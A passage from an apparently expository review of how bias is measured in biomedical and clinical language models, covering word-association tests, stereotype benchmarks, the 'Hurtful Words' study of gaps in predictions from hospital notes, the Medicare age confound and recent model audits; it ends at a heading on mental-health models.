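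Gray and colleagues found that SD-WEAT scores varied less than WEAT scores when they retrained a model, and that the two scores correlated at 0.786 across ten standard word lists in GloVe. In BioBERT, however, the tests sometimes gave conflicting results. When the lists paired European and African American names with pleasant and unpleasant words, the WEAT score was significant (0.88, P < 0.001) and the SD-WEAT score was not (0.73, P = 0.28). When they paired mental and physical diseases with words for temporary and permanent, the WEAT score was almost zero (0.01) and the SD-WEAT score was highly significant (0.59, P < 0.001).

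### Seven medical word lists and six models

Gray and Wu (2025), in *Benchmarking bias in embeddings of healthcare AI models*, took SD-WEAT into medicine. They work at the US Food and Drug Administration, and they built seven lists:

| List | Conditions | Number | Group words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex-specific | At least 99 cases in one sex for each case in the other, such as prostate and ovarian cancer | 12 | Male, female |
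| Sex-skewed | A ratio of at least 3:1, which adds conditions such as colour blindness and osteoporosis | 22 | Male, female |
| Sex-neutral | A ratio of at most 1.25:1, such as meningitis and cellulitis | 10 | Male, female |
| Drug reactions | Side effects reported much more often for one sex | 20 | Male, female |
| Hereditary | Genetic diseases found mainly in Finns or in Ashkenazi Jews | 10 | Finnish, Ashkenazi Jewish |
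| Racial prevalence | Conditions with a larger excess over white Americans among Black or among Hispanic Americans | 8 | Black, Hispanic, white |
| Control | The sex-specific conditions again | 12 | Black, Hispanic, white |

They started the sex-specific and sex-skewed lists from a Wikipedia article on sex differences in medicine, then looked for government or peer-reviewed sources that confirmed each ratio. They left out any term missing from GloVe's vocabulary, which excluded many rare diseases and kept the hereditary list short.

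They tested GloVe, BERT, BioBERT, the general generative model GPT-2, BioGPT, and LegalBERT, a BERT-style model trained on legislation, court cases and contracts. An asterisk marks scores with P below 0.05.

| Model | Sex-specific | Sex-skewed | Sex-neutral | Drug reactions | Hereditary | Racial prevalence | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.900* | 0.833* | 0.553 | 0.255 | 0.659 | 0.556 | 0.563 |
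| BERT | 0.537 | 0.555* | 0.938 | 0.264 | 0.343 | 0.637 | 0.700* |
| LegalBERT | 0.400* | 0.200 | 0.749 | 0.675 | 0.348* | 0.663* | 0.302 |
| BioBERT | 0.727* | 0.608* | 0.558 | 0.603 | 0.844* | 0.868* | 0.652 |
| GPT-2 | 0.449* | 0.248 | 0.588 | 0.477* | 0.626 | 0.421 | 0.394 |
| BioGPT | 0.912* | 0.596* | 0.447* | 0.341 | 0.647 | 0.823 | 0.466 |

BioBERT's results are significant on both lists of sex-linked conditions and both lists of ethnicity-linked conditions, but not on the sex-neutral list or the control. This is the pattern one would hope for in a model that had learned medical facts.

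Gray and Wu also added sixteen unrelated words, such as "rock" and "laptop", to the male and female words and checked which words had the largest effects. In BioBERT, "woman", "she" and "her" had the largest effects for the female-linked conditions, which suggests the associations run in the right direction. On the sex-neutral list, the gender words did not stand out, though "book" did.

BioGPT's result is also significant on the sex-neutral list (P = 0.012), where there is no medical reason for an association. This could be a harmful bias, or it could be chance, since about two of 42 tests would pass the 5% threshold even if no model had any associations.

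BERT's result on the control list is harder to attribute to chance (P < 0.001) and implies that the choice between Black, Hispanic and white words affects how BERT separates prostate cancer from ovarian cancer. But Gray and Wu found no significant results when they ran ordinary WEAT on each pair of groups. The closest was Black against Hispanic, with an effect size of 0.822 and a P value of 0.084. The tests can disagree because WEAT calculates significance by shuffling the twelve conditions, while SD-WEAT does so by replacing the group words with random ones.

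Gray and Wu suggest that BERT didn't understand the terms. They may be right, but then a significant score is treated as evidence of knowledge on one list and of confusion on another. The score alone can't show which explanation is correct.

### What a significant score shows

The raw scores can't be compared across lists or models because random words also produce some spread, and the amount depends on the model and the conditions. BERT's 0.938 on the sex-neutral list is the highest number in the table but is not significant, while BioGPT's 0.447 on the same list is. On the hereditary list, LegalBERT's 0.348 is significant and BERT's 0.343 is not. Scores are informative only when compared with the random-word baseline, so BERT's higher score doesn't mean it is twice as biased as BioGPT about sex-neutral conditions.

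Whether a significant score is a problem depends on how the model is used. Gray and Wu point out that a high score on the sex-specific list is desirable in a diagnostic tool, unless its users are worried about overlooking breast cancer in men. They leave health professionals to decide which associations are acceptable for a given use.

The SD-WEAT score also can't show whether an association has the right strength. A model could associate osteoporosis mainly or exclusively with women, and the test doesn't compare either association with the real ratio of women to men among patients.

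Caliskan-Islam and colleagues measured how strongly GloVe associated each of 50 occupations with women and found a correlation of 0.90 with the actual percentage of women in each job. Replacing jobs with diseases and employment figures with prevalence would test whether a medical model's associations match the facts.

### Checking gender associations against the medical literature

Sogancioglu, Mijsters and colleagues (2021), in *Gender bias in (non)-contextual clinical word embeddings for stereotypical medical categories*, made a rougher comparison of this kind. They call an association accurate if it matches a real difference between the sexes and conflicting if medical statistics don't support it. Associating breast cancer with women is accurate, for example, because about 280,000 American women and 2,000 American men were expected to get it in 2021.

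They tested Alsentzer and colleagues' ClinicalBERT and BioWordVec, a set of fixed embeddings. Both had trained on notes from the same Boston hospital. From pairs such as "he" and "she", the software calculated a gender direction g, the line along which male and female words differ most. It then measured how far each medical term lay along that line:

Direct Bias = (1/N) × Σ |cos(w, g)|

The number of terms per category (N) was 221 for mental disorders, 15 for sexually transmitted diseases and 639 for personality traits. BioWordVec averaged 0.08, 0.04 and 0.05 on these categories, and ClinicalBERT averaged 0.03, 0.04 and 0.03. These averages ignore direction, but Sogancioglu and colleagues also published signed scores for five disorders, with positive scores for those closer to women.

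| Disorder | ClinicalBERT | BioWordVec | Medical literature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression | −0.11 | −0.01 | More common in women |
| Antisocial personality disorder | 0.10 | 0.19 | More common in men |
| Obsessive-compulsive disorder | 0.09 | 0.15 | No marked difference |
| Bipolar disorder | 0.06 | 0.09 | No marked difference |
| Schizophrenia | 0.04 | 0.06 | No marked difference |

All five examples conflict with the literature, and two point the wrong way. SD-WEAT would have discarded this information. But these examples were chosen because they conflict, so they don't show how many of the 221 disorders have the wrong association. Some of the numbers are also tiny. Without a baseline from random words, there is little reason to treat BioWordVec's −0.01 for depression as an association. ClinicalBERT's male association for depression also fits poorly with a fill-in-the-blank check in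 the same study, where the model favoured a woman in a sentence about a suicide note.

The medical literature is an uncertain standard for judging bias. Women are diagnosed with depression more often than men, but Sogancioglu and colleagues cite evidence that this partly reflects how men and women cope with distress and how doctors treat them. Some men diagnosed with substance abuse may have underlying depression. The study is inconsistent about what this implies, and by its standards an association of mental illness with either sex would be wrong. Sogancioglu and colleagues first argue that an association with women would be conflicting, because diagnosis rates reflect social bias, but later use the higher rate of depression in women as evidence that an association with men is conflicting.

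A third possible standard is the hospital's own records. Men made up 56% of its patients and received more of the mental disorder diagnoses. An embedding could match those records and still conflict with national statistics.

### Stereotypes about Black and LGBTQ+ patients

In *Addressing Healthcare-related Racial and LGBTQ+ Biases in Pretrained Language Models*, Xie, Hassanpour and Vosoughi (2024) rewrote SEAT and StereoSet using medical conditions that earlier research had identified as stereotypes. For Black patients, they compared conditions including hypertension, obesity and sickle cell anaemia with others such as chickenpox, meningitis and scoliosis. For LGBTQ+ patients, they compared HIV and mental illness with conditions such as asthma and osteoporosis.

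In the SEAT version, a positive effect size means that the model associates the minority group with the stereotyped conditions more than it does the comparison group. The StereoSet version uses templates such as "A [group] patient has [condition]" and reports how often the model prefers the stereotyped sentence, with 50% as the ideal. Xie and colleagues tested 15 models. These are the four biomedical ones, each below a general counterpart:

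| Model | Race: SEAT | Race: stereotype preferred (%) | LGBTQ+: SEAT | LGBTQ+: stereotype preferred (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (large) | 0.347 | 74.52 | 0.315 | 75.53 |
| PubMedBERT | 0.777 | 82.32 | 0.417 | 77.74 |
| BART (base) | −0.393 | 73.45 | 0.472 | 77.93 |
| BioBART | −0.577 | 83.65 | 0.496 | 84.65 |
| GPT-2 | −0.578 | 73.65 | −0.112 | 80.36 |
| BioGPT | −0.684 | 78.39 | −0.310 | 88.74 |
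| Llama 2 (13 billion parameters) | 0.350 | 78.54 | −0.364 | 83.54 |
| BiomedGPT | −0.805 | 81.11 | 0.504 | 86.32 |

Every biomedical model preferred the stereotyped sentence more often than its counterpart did. Xie and colleagues suggest that additional training on biomedical text amplifies associations already in the model. This can't explain PubMedBERT's result, because Gu and colleagues trained that model from scratch on biomedical abstracts.

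Another possibility is that the models learned some medicine. Sickle cell anaemia is far more common among Black Americans, so a well-informed model should not score 50% on that item. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that some of these associations are medically necessary and leave it to medical professionals to separate them from the prejudices. Because the published scores combine the two, a higher score could mean more prejudice, more knowledge or both.

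The two tests also contradict each other. On SEAT, BioGPT associates the stereotyped conditions less strongly with Black patients than with white patients. On the StereoSet version, it assigns the stereotype a higher probability 78% of the time. One likely reason is that some conditions are common in everyone. A model that assigns hypertension a higher probability than scoliosis for any patient would score above 50% on items that change only the condition. Items that change only the patient avoid this problem, but each model's overall score combines both kinds. SEAT compares the groups directly, so a condition's overall frequency should matter less.

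Xie and colleagues then tried three ways to remove the associations. The most successful, SentenceDebias, finds the directions in the embeddings that capture a bias and subtracts them. They report that it reduced bias in 51 of 60 tests. Another subtraction method did less well, and extra training with parts of the network randomly switched off sometimes made the bias worse.

The size of the improvement is less certain, because the paper's table of changes doesn't match its caption. The caption defines a change as the score after debiasing minus the score before, but the count of 51 successes makes sense only if positive numbers are improvements. On that reading, PubMedBERT's racial effect size fell from 0.777 to about 0.56, and its preference for racial stereotypes fell from 82% to about 72%. Across all 15 models, the average preference fell only from 74% to 71% for race and from 78% to 74%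 for LGBTQ+ stereotypes. BiomedGPT's preference for racial stereotypes rose by 15 points.

Debiasing only slightly reduced the biomedical models' accuracy on practical tasks. With SentenceDebias, PubMedBERT's score for answering questions about biomedical abstracts fell from 55.8 to 54.3, and BiomedGPT's fell from 76.1 to 73.9. Xie and colleagues suspect that the method removed some useful medical information along with the stereotypes. That is plausible, but the test has only 500 questions, so drops this small could easily be due to chance.

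### Using a language model to rewrite the test

Writing word lists and templates for every field takes a lot of work. Quiroga, Bravo-Marquez and Barriere (2025), in *Adapting Bias Evaluation to Domain Contexts using Generative Models*, used language models to do it. They started with two general sets of templates, one for testing sentiment classifiers and one for testing toxic-comment detectors, and adapted them to Twitter and Wikipedia discussion pages. They did not try medical text.

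The procedure needs only a prompt, which gives the language model fifteen real examples from the target domain and instructs it to rewrite a template in the same style, keeping the meaning and emotion and mentioning the person exactly once. For Twitter, "[X] is angry" might become "[X] is losing it fr". The researchers used Mixtral and two sizes of Llama 3, all openly released.

Quiroga and colleagues used real text as the standard for judging whether the new templates measured bias better. They collected 475 tweets and 388 comments that mentioned a person by name. They put names typical of 38 countries into the original templates, the rewritten ones and the real sentences, and ran the same classifiers on all three. Each country's score was 1 minus the absolute difference between its average output and the average for all countries. If sentences with Spanish names averaged 0.207 and the overall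 average was 0.199, Spain would score 1 − 0.008 = 0.992.

The original templates sometimes predicted results on the real sentences poorly, with correlations between country scores as low as 0.49 for sentiment and 0.24 for toxicity. The rewritten templates generally came closer, with higher correlations and smaller average errors, and they reduced the errors in every comparison of male and female names or nouns. But a country's score, like SD-WEAT, ignores the direction of bias. Two sets of templates can therefore agree closely even if one makes a classifier rate Spanish names more negatively and the other makes it rate them more positively.

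The checks on the rewriting were weaker. Quiroga and colleagues compared each rewritten template with its original using the cosine similarity of their sentence embeddings. The averages ranged from 0.51 to 0.72, which they considered moderate to high. No people checked whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, though the researchers call human evaluation essential. Some rewrites also exaggerated the style they imitated. The smaller Llama model used 6.2 emojis per tweet, compared with 0.37 in real tweets, though Mixtral was close at 0.38.

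Rewriting templates to resemble hospital notes would be harder. Changing a symptom or its severity could change the correct diagnosis, even if the rewritten template had a similarity of 0.6. The check against real text would also need adapting, because the notes most researchers use have placeholders instead of names.

In *Evaluate Bias without Manual Test Sets*, Gao, Wan and colleagues (2025) present BiasLens, a method that uses no hand-written test sentences. It finds a direction inside a general language model for each of three concepts, such as "doctor", "male" and "female", and measures how much closer the first direction is to one of the other two. In a simulated clinical setting, they found a link between patients' insurance status and the model's diagnostic assessments.

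Gao and colleagues report that BiasLens agrees strongly with established measures, but the agreement varied widely. For one Llama model, the correlations with six established measures ranged from −0.94 to 1.00. The BiasLens score is also an absolute difference, so it would not show on its own whether insured or uninsured patients were worse off.

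## A model trained on hospital notes, tested on 57 clinical predictions

Intrinsic tests don't show how a clinical model performs on actual patients. In *Hurtful Words*, Zhang and colleagues ran an intrinsic and an extrinsic test on the same model. They trained it on hospital notes, measured how strongly it associated various conditions with men and women, and then used it to predict 57 outcomes for real patients.

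### Two million notes from one hospital

The notes come from MIMIC-III, the Boston intensive-care database used to train both models named ClinicalBERT. It covers 38,597 adults and 7,870 newborns treated at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center between 2001 and 2012. Hospitals rarely release notes, so many clinical models have been trained on this collection. Naseem, Dunn and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking for biomedical natural language processing tasks with a domain specific ALBERT*, give its size as 0.5 billion words, compared with 4.5 billion for the abstracts in PubMed, the main index of biomedical papers.

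Zhang and colleagues trained SciBERT further on these notes. They also tested the original SciBERT, so they could see what the extra training had changed.

### The log-probability bias score

The intrinsic test uses a score from Kurita, Vyas and colleagues (2019), in *Measuring Bias in Contextualized Word Representations*. If a model gives "he" a higher probability than "she" in a sentence about HIV, the reason could be the word "HIV", or it could be that the model favours "he" in any sentence. The score separates the two in four steps:

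1. Hide the pronoun in "___ has HIV" and record the probability that the model gives "he".
2. Hide the condition as well, leaving "___ has ___", and record the probability of "he" again. This is the prior.
3. Divide the first probability by the prior and take the logarithm.
4. Do the same for "she" and subtract the result.

Here is an invented example with natural logarithms:

| | "He" | "She" |
|---|---|---|
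| Probability with the condition visible | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| Probability with the condition hidden (prior) | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Score | log(0.60 / 0.40) = 0.41 | log(0.10 / 0.20) = −0.69 |

The difference is log 3, or 1.10. "He" is six times as probable as "she" in the full sentence but only twice as probable when the condition is hidden, so the word "HIV" accounts for a factor of three. If the probabilities had stayed at 0.40 and 0.20, the difference would have been zero, even though "he" would still have been twice as probable.

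Kurita and colleagues tested BERT on five of WEAT's standard topics and found a significant association in all five with their own score, but in none with WEAT. They also built a coreference system on BERT and checked whether it failed more often to match female pronouns to anyone when the topic leaned male. They describe the bias score and the system's behaviour as highly correlated, but the correlation coefficient was only 0.207.

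### From two significant topics to seven

Zhang and colleagues wrote between 256 and 18,000 sentences for each of eight topics, in the shorthand of real notes. One sentence describes an 82-year-old patient with "a hx of cvd" (a history of cardiovascular disease). The table gives the male score minus the female score, so a positive number means a lean towards men. An asterisk marks a significant difference (P < 0.01). The last column is not from the paper and is explained below.

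| Topic | SciBERT | After training on notes | Men among patients with the topic in their notes | Difference the records imply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addiction | −0.11 | 0.54* | 57.4% | 0.05 |
| Heart disease | −0.13* | 0.62* | 58.7% | 0.11 |
| Diabetes | −0.15 | 1.07* | 56.3% | 0.01 |
| "Do not resuscitate" orders | 0.04 | 0.72* | 51.9% | −0.17 |
| Painkillers | −0.83 | −0.18 | 56.9% | 0.03 |
| HIV | −0.19 | 1.86* | 64.6% | 0.36 |
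| Hypertension | −0.02 | 0.84* | 55.8% | −0.01 |
| Mental illness | −0.25* | 0.35* | 48.4% | −0.31 |

Before training on the notes, SciBERT showed significant gender differences on two topics, both towards women. After training, it showed them on seven, all towards men. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the model learned the gender balance of the notes, where men were the majority for almost every topic.

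That explanation is incomplete, because dividing by the prior should cancel an overall majority. Men made up about 56% of the patients in the prediction tasks. If a condition were equally common in both sexes, about 56% of the patients who had it would also be men, and a model that reproduced the records would show no difference. The last column applies this reasoning to each topic. It gives log[(m / (1 − m)) / (0.561 / 0.439)], where m is the share of men. On every topic except painkillers, the model leans further towards men than the records imply. The comparison is rough, because the model's prior for a sentence with two blanks may not match the share of men in the hospital.

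Hypertension is about as common in American women as in men. In this hospital's billing codes it was slightly more common in women (42% against 40%). These figures correct a table whose male and female columns appear to be swapped, since the overall averages only work out if they are exchanged. Yet the model's score of 0.84 means that mentioning hypertension more than doubled the odds of a male word over a female one, assuming the score uses natural logarithms.

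The majority explanation fits the result for mental illness even less well. Women were 51.6% of the patients whose notes mentioned it, and SciBERT already leaned towards women, but training on the notes moved the model towards men.

The sizes of these differences are more informative than the asterisks. Many of the thousands of sentences are near-copies that differ only in the patient's age or an abbreviation, so they aren't independent pieces of evidence. Even so, the differences contrast sharply with the results on StereoSet, where BioClinicalBERT, which was trained on the same notes, scored within five points of the ideal on gender items.

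### Fifty-seven predictions

The extrinsic test covers 57 yes-or-no tasks. One is to predict death in hospital from the first 48 hours of notes. The other 56 are 28 diagnosis tasks that the model performs twice, once with all of a patient's notes and once with only the first note. The 28 tasks cover 25 groups of conditions, such as pneumonia and shock, and three broad categories, such as any chronic disease.

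Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on the model's embeddings of the notes, the patient's age and three standard scores for severity of illness, without fine-tuning the model itself. For each task, they used one cut-off for all patients, chosen to give the best F1 score on a separate set of patients. To test which gaps were significant, they recalculated each one on 1,000 random resamples of the test patients.

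The table shows how many of the 57 tasks had a significant gap and, in brackets, how many of those gaps favoured the group. A parity gap favours a group if the model flagged its members more often.

| Group | Recall | Parity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 13 (8) | 25 (9) | 20 (16) |
| English speakers | 7 (2) | 17 (2) | 9 (8) |
| White patients | 4 (3) | 22 (18) | 12 (2) |
| Black patients | 5 (1) | 18 (13) | 11 (2) |
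| Hispanic patients | 7 (0) | 18 (0) | 20 (20) |
| Asian patients | 8 (5) | 7 (7) | 8 (4) |
| Medicare | 33 (28) | 51 (47) | 48 (3) |
| Medicaid | 20 (4) | 31 (6) | 30 (25) |
| Private insurance | 15 (1) | 41 (1) | 40 (39) |

The counts for ethnicity and insurance are not directly comparable with those for gender and language. Ethnicity and insurance each have more than two groups, so Zhang and colleagues compared each group with whichever other group differed from it most, which makes a significant result more likely.

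Some of these gaps are probably due to chance. With 57 tests at the 5% level, about three would be significant even if the model treated everyone alike. After a standard correction for multiple testing, the number of significant recall gaps fell from 13 to 6 for gender, from 7 to 1 for language and from 4 to 0 for white patients. Hispanic patients still had 7, none in their favour.

The corrected table is inconsistent with the main one. The count for Medicare rises from 33 to 35, although a correction can only remove significant results, so the two tables must calculate significance differently. The direction of the gaps also differs. In the main table, 9 of 25 parity gaps favour men, but in the corrected one about two-thirds of 23 do. This makes it unclear which sex the six remaining recall gaps favour, and weakens the claim that the model works better for men.

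The results for Hispanic patients are more consistent. Wherever there was a significant gap, the model flagged them less often, missed more of their illnesses and gave them fewer false alarms. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Hispanic patients use less health care, which could leave less in their records, but they did not test this.

They also did not check whether results on the intrinsic test predicted results on the extrinsic one. Heart disease, diabetes and hypertension appear in both tests, so they could have compared the model's male lean on each condition with its recall gap. The study shows that one model had both kinds of bias, but not that the two are connected.

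### How much of the Medicare gap could be age?

Medicare is the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, and Medicaid is mainly for people on low incomes. The model usually flagged Medicare patients more often, found more of their illnesses and gave them more false alarms. A single cut-off produces this pattern whenever a condition is more common in one group, and many of these conditions are more common in older people.

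Zhang and colleagues did not publish base rates by insurance, but we can check whether plausible ones would be enough. Disorders of heart rhythm affected 31.6% of patients. Given all the notes, the model ranked a random patient with such a disorder above a random patient without one 78% of the time. Suppose the base rate was 36% among Medicare patients, who were 55.6% of the sample, and 26% among everyone else, which matches the overall rate. Suppose too that the model ranks patients equally well in both groups, that its scores are accurate risks, that the evidence behind them has a bell-shaped spread, and that it flags anyone with a risk above 30%.

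| | Medicare | Others |
|---|---|---|
| All patients flagged | 53% | 34% |
| Ill patients flagged (recall) | 79% | 64% |
| Healthy patients left unflagged (specificity) | 62% | 77% |

A ten-point difference in the base rate produces gaps of about 15 points in recall and specificity, in the directions that Zhang and colleagues usually found, even when the model interprets both groups' notes equally well. So base rates could explain most of the Medicare pattern, although the calculation can't show that they do. They are a less natural explanation for the five tasks where recall was worse for Medicare patients, unless those conditions were less common among these patients.

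Evidence from X-rays supports the same conclusion. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026) examined 117 models and found that patients aged 60 or over accounted for 81% of the Medicare images, compared with 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, the rate of false alarms differed significantly by insurance in 116 of the models. When the researchers compared only patients in the same age band, the number of models with a significant difference fell to 18.

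Some of that fall comes from smaller groups, which make any difference harder to detect. The median difference fell from 0.089 to 0.063, while the difference expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054. But the excess over chance shrank from 0.069 to 0.009. The same comparison on the clinical notes would show how much of their Medicare gap is due to age.

Even if age explains the gap, younger patients who are ill still go unflagged more often.

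### Training a model to hide a patient's gender

Zhang and colleagues tried to remove the gaps with adversarial debiasing. During pretraining, a second network predicts the patient's gender from the language model's embeddings. Training improves this network's predictions while adjusting the language model to make gender harder to predict. The language model also keeps learning to fill in hidden words.

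The number of significant recall gaps by gender fell from 13 to 9, but the counts for parity (25) and specificity (20) did not change. Accuracy was almost unaffected. The finished embeddings still encoded gender. A new classifier trained on them could rank a random patient of one sex above a random patient of the other 87% of the time, compared with 92% before debiasing.

Debiasing for other attributes did no better. The number of recall gaps for Medicare went from 33 to 34. For language it stayed at 7, but the number still significant after correction for multiple testing rose from 1 to 5. Debiasing for insurance was unlikely to remove differences due to age, because the prediction network received each patient's age separately. Clinical models also respond to an age written in the notes. In *Clinical Outcome Prediction from Admission Notes using Self-Supervised Knowledge Integration* (2021),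 researchers changed the age in 20 notes, and the risk of death predicted by CORe, one of the models that Robinson later ran on StereoSet, mostly rose with age.

Removing gender from the embeddings more completely might have been worse for patients. If the embeddings contained no information about gender, predictions based on them could not depend on it, and the model would flag men and women at the same rate. That would close the parity gap, but equal rates are the wrong target when base rates differ, as they do for coronary atherosclerosis (about 38% of the men and 26% of the women in the data, after correcting for the swapped columns). Zhang and colleagues raise this objection and suggest debiasing during fine-tuning instead, when the diagnoses are available and the model can be trained for equal recall.

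Still, leaving out group information seems to help in some cases. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, published in August 2026, used emergency records from MIMIC-IV, the successor to MIMIC-III, to predict who would need admission. The model was not a language model. Giving it patients' race lowered its recall for Black and Hispanic patients, perhaps because past admissions already reflected unequal treatment.

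Changing the cut-off is a simpler remedy. *Stigmatizing Language in Gender-Expansive Patient Records*, also from August 2026, tested models that look for stigmatising language in MIMIC-IV notes. The models missed more of it in notes about gender-expansive patients, a term that covers transgender and non-binary people. Adjusting the cut-offs reduced the gaps without retraining the models.

### Billing codes and a single hospital

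The labels in *Hurtful Words* come from codes that the hospital's billing department assigned after each stay. If doctors overlooked heart disease in some women, the codes would omit it too. A model that missed it in the same women would then be scored as correct, and the measured recall gap would be smaller than the real one.

Other kinds of label have similar problems. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models*, from 2024, treated recorded readmissions as the truth, but the state database left out patients who returned to a hospital in another state or who needed to return but did not. According to the study, such omissions are more likely to affect disadvantaged patients.

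The results also come from intensive care in one hospital, and a model's accuracy can change sharply elsewhere. In *Fine-Tune, Don't Prompt, Your Language Model to Identify Biased Language* (2026), a clinical model called GatorTron scored 0.96 on obstetric and gynaecological notes like those used to fine-tune it, and 0.71 on notes from MIMIC-IV. Other tasks transfer better. In *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model called Lang1 that was fine-tuned to predict readmissions in New York did almost as well on MIMIC-III as a version fine-tuned on MIMIC-III itself. But these are overall scores, and a model could keep its accuracy in a new hospital while the gaps between groups changed.

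Zhang and colleagues did not test combinations of attributes either. Suppose the model missed many illnesses in Black women but few in Black men or white women. The averages for all women and for all Black patients would both understate the problem, and the gap might not be statistically significant for either group.

### Filling in a diagnosis

Kim, Kim and Johnson (2023), in *Race, Gender, and Age Biases in Biomedical Masked Language Models*, tested associations in the opposite direction. They gave a model the patient's group and hid the illness, as in "A woman is diagnosed with ___", instead of giving it the illness and hiding the patient's gender. They then compared the illnesses each model predicted for different groups.

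The overlap score is 2n / (a + b), where the two lists of predictions contain a and b illnesses and share n of them. It is 1 if the lists are identical and 0 if they share no illnesses. Clinical-Longformer, in the last row, is a long-document model further trained on MIMIC-III.

| Model | Women and men | Young and old | Average across pairs of races |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
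| BioBERT | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| ClinicalBERT | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| Clinical-Longformer | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.68 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the biomedical models are less biased than BERT on gender and more biased on race and age. The evidence is weak because the lists seem to be short. Two lists of seven illnesses would score 0.71 with five in common and 0.86 with six, so the whole difference between BERT and ClinicalBERT on gender could come from a single illness.

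A high overlap isn't always good, either, since old and young people get different illnesses. The score also doesn't measure whether the predicted illnesses are sensible. BioBERT's top prediction was malaria for every group except men, for whom it was tuberculosis. ClinicalBERT usually chose pneumonia. For these prompts, the top diagnosis depended more on the model than on the patient.

In a second experiment, Kim and colleagues looked for two biases known from studies of doctors. Doctors have tended to underestimate the chance of coronary artery disease in women and younger people, and to refer women and Black patients less often for cardiac catheterisation, a procedure to examine or treat the heart. Kim and colleagues measured the probability the model gave to a group word, such as "woman", in a sentence about the disease or procedure. They also calculated the CrowS-Pairs score, which involves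 keeping the group word visible and hiding the words the paired sentences share, one at a time.

The measures disagreed in all four comparisons:

| Comparison | Group favoured by word probability | Group favoured by CrowS-Pairs score |
|---|---|---|
| Coronary artery disease, by gender | Women | Men |
| Coronary artery disease, by age | Young | Old |
| Catheterisation, by gender | Men | Women |
| Catheterisation, by race | White | Black |

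One possible reason the measures disagree is that Kim and colleagues did not divide the word probabilities by a prior, so the probabilities partly reflect how common each group word is. A researcher who had used only one measure could have reported that the models shared doctors' biases about catheterisation or that they reversed them, depending on the measure chosen.

### Audits of newer clinical models

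Many developers of medical prediction models do not test for unequal errors. *Reporting of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, a review from March 2025, covered 45 prominent articles on models for heart disease and COVID-19, and none reported a fairness metric. Sometimes they lack the data. *Geriatric syndromes extraction from discharge summaries*, published in July 2026, describes a model built to find problems of old age in hospital notes. The researchers could not compare its performance across groups because the organisations that controlled the data did not let them link the notes to patient identifiers.

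Even when developers report results by group, their summaries can hide large differences. *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes NYUTron, a BERT-type model trained on 7.25 million notes from four New York hospitals. Its accuracy at predicting readmission varied with patients' demographics and with the hospital department, and the researchers left the causes to future work. Its 2026 successor, Lang1, performed above chance in every group by age, sex, race, ethnicity and borough, with what Jiang and colleagues call moderate variation. Above chance is a low standard, because a model that ranked patients correctly 80% of the time in one group and 55% in another would meet it.

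*EHR2Path* (2025) likewise reports broadly similar performance by sex for a model trained on MIMIC-IV. But the model's F1 score on discharge diagnoses was 0.43 for men and 0.51 for women, and the margins of error do not overlap. This score gives rare and common diagnoses equal weight, so conditions that mostly affect one sex might explain some of the difference.

Results for one system are also weak evidence about another, even on the same patients. *Early Risk Prediction with Temporally and Contextually Grounded Clinical Language Processing* (2025) compared four systems that predict risk from clinical text. On MIMIC-IV, recall was 12 to 20 points higher for women in three of them and 10 points higher for men in the fourth.

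Age stands out in several of the recent audits. *EarlyDx* (2026) tests how well models diagnose emergency patients. Performance was roughly level across race, sex and language, but all four models tested by group did worse the older the patients were. The F1 score of the researchers' own model fell from 0.80 in the youngest group to 0.72 in the oldest, and that of Nemotron, a general model, fell from 0.49 to 0.35. Scores were also lower for Medicare patients, whereas in *Hurtful Words* recall was usually higher for them.

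Both results can be true. A yes-or-no classifier can find more illness in older patients simply because it flags more of them. A model that has to list all of a patient's diagnoses has no such advantage, and older patients often have more conditions to identify. *Pancreatic cancer risk prediction using deep sequential modeling*, published in September 2025, reports that a model trained on diagnosis and medication codes, with no notes, also ranked patients aged 65 and over less accurately (0.82) than those aged 50 to 64 (0.86).

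Large gaps can also affect groups that most studies are too small to examine. *Toward structuring real-world data*, from 2023, tested models that extract details of cancers from medical records. Performance was similar across nearly all groups, but accuracy at identifying the site of a tumour was 48.3% for Native Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients and 69.6% for white patients. Words that could reveal ethnicity, such as surnames and place names, made up fewer than 2% of the words to which the model gave most weight, so a counterfactual test that changed them would probably have missed the gap.

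With few patients, even a large gap may not be significant. P-WIN, which is not a language model, predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate. It detected 83% of deteriorations in white patients and 57% in Black patients. Because the P value was 0.07, *P-WIN deployment*, published in October 2026, describes the model as fair across demographic groups. The margin of error for Black patients ran from 33% to 81%, so the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from almost zero to about 50 points. *KAISEN* (2026), a study of how bias audits fail, points out that a clean result looks the same whether there is no disparity, the audit examined the wrong features, or the group was too small to reveal anything.

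## Models trained on mental-health text

Hospital records usually give a patient's age, sex and race, so researchers can compare a clinical model's errors between groups. Models for mental health mostly learn from anonymous forum posts, which rarely include these details. The few available tests suggest that training on such posts narrows some gaps between groups and widens others.

### What the models learn from

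Ji and colleagues trained MentalBERT and its RoBERTa-based counterpart, MentalRoBERTa, on posts from seven Reddit forums, including ones for bipolar disorder and suicidal thoughts. They hoped the models would help social workers find people who need early support, and warned that the output is not a diagnosis. MentalRoBERTa had an F1 score of 93.4 at identifying users with depression in one Reddit dataset, against 92.3 for RoBERTa. ClinicalBERT, which was trained on hospital notes, did worse on this dataset than plain BERT (75.4 against 88.5).

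Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built MentaLLaMA, a generative model, only by fine-tuning Llama 2. They used 105,000 examples from ten existing datasets, mostly of social media posts. Each example pairs a post and its label with an explanation, usually written by ChatGPT. A user can, for instance, ask whether a post shows signs of depression and get an answer with reasons.

### Who posts, and what the labels mean

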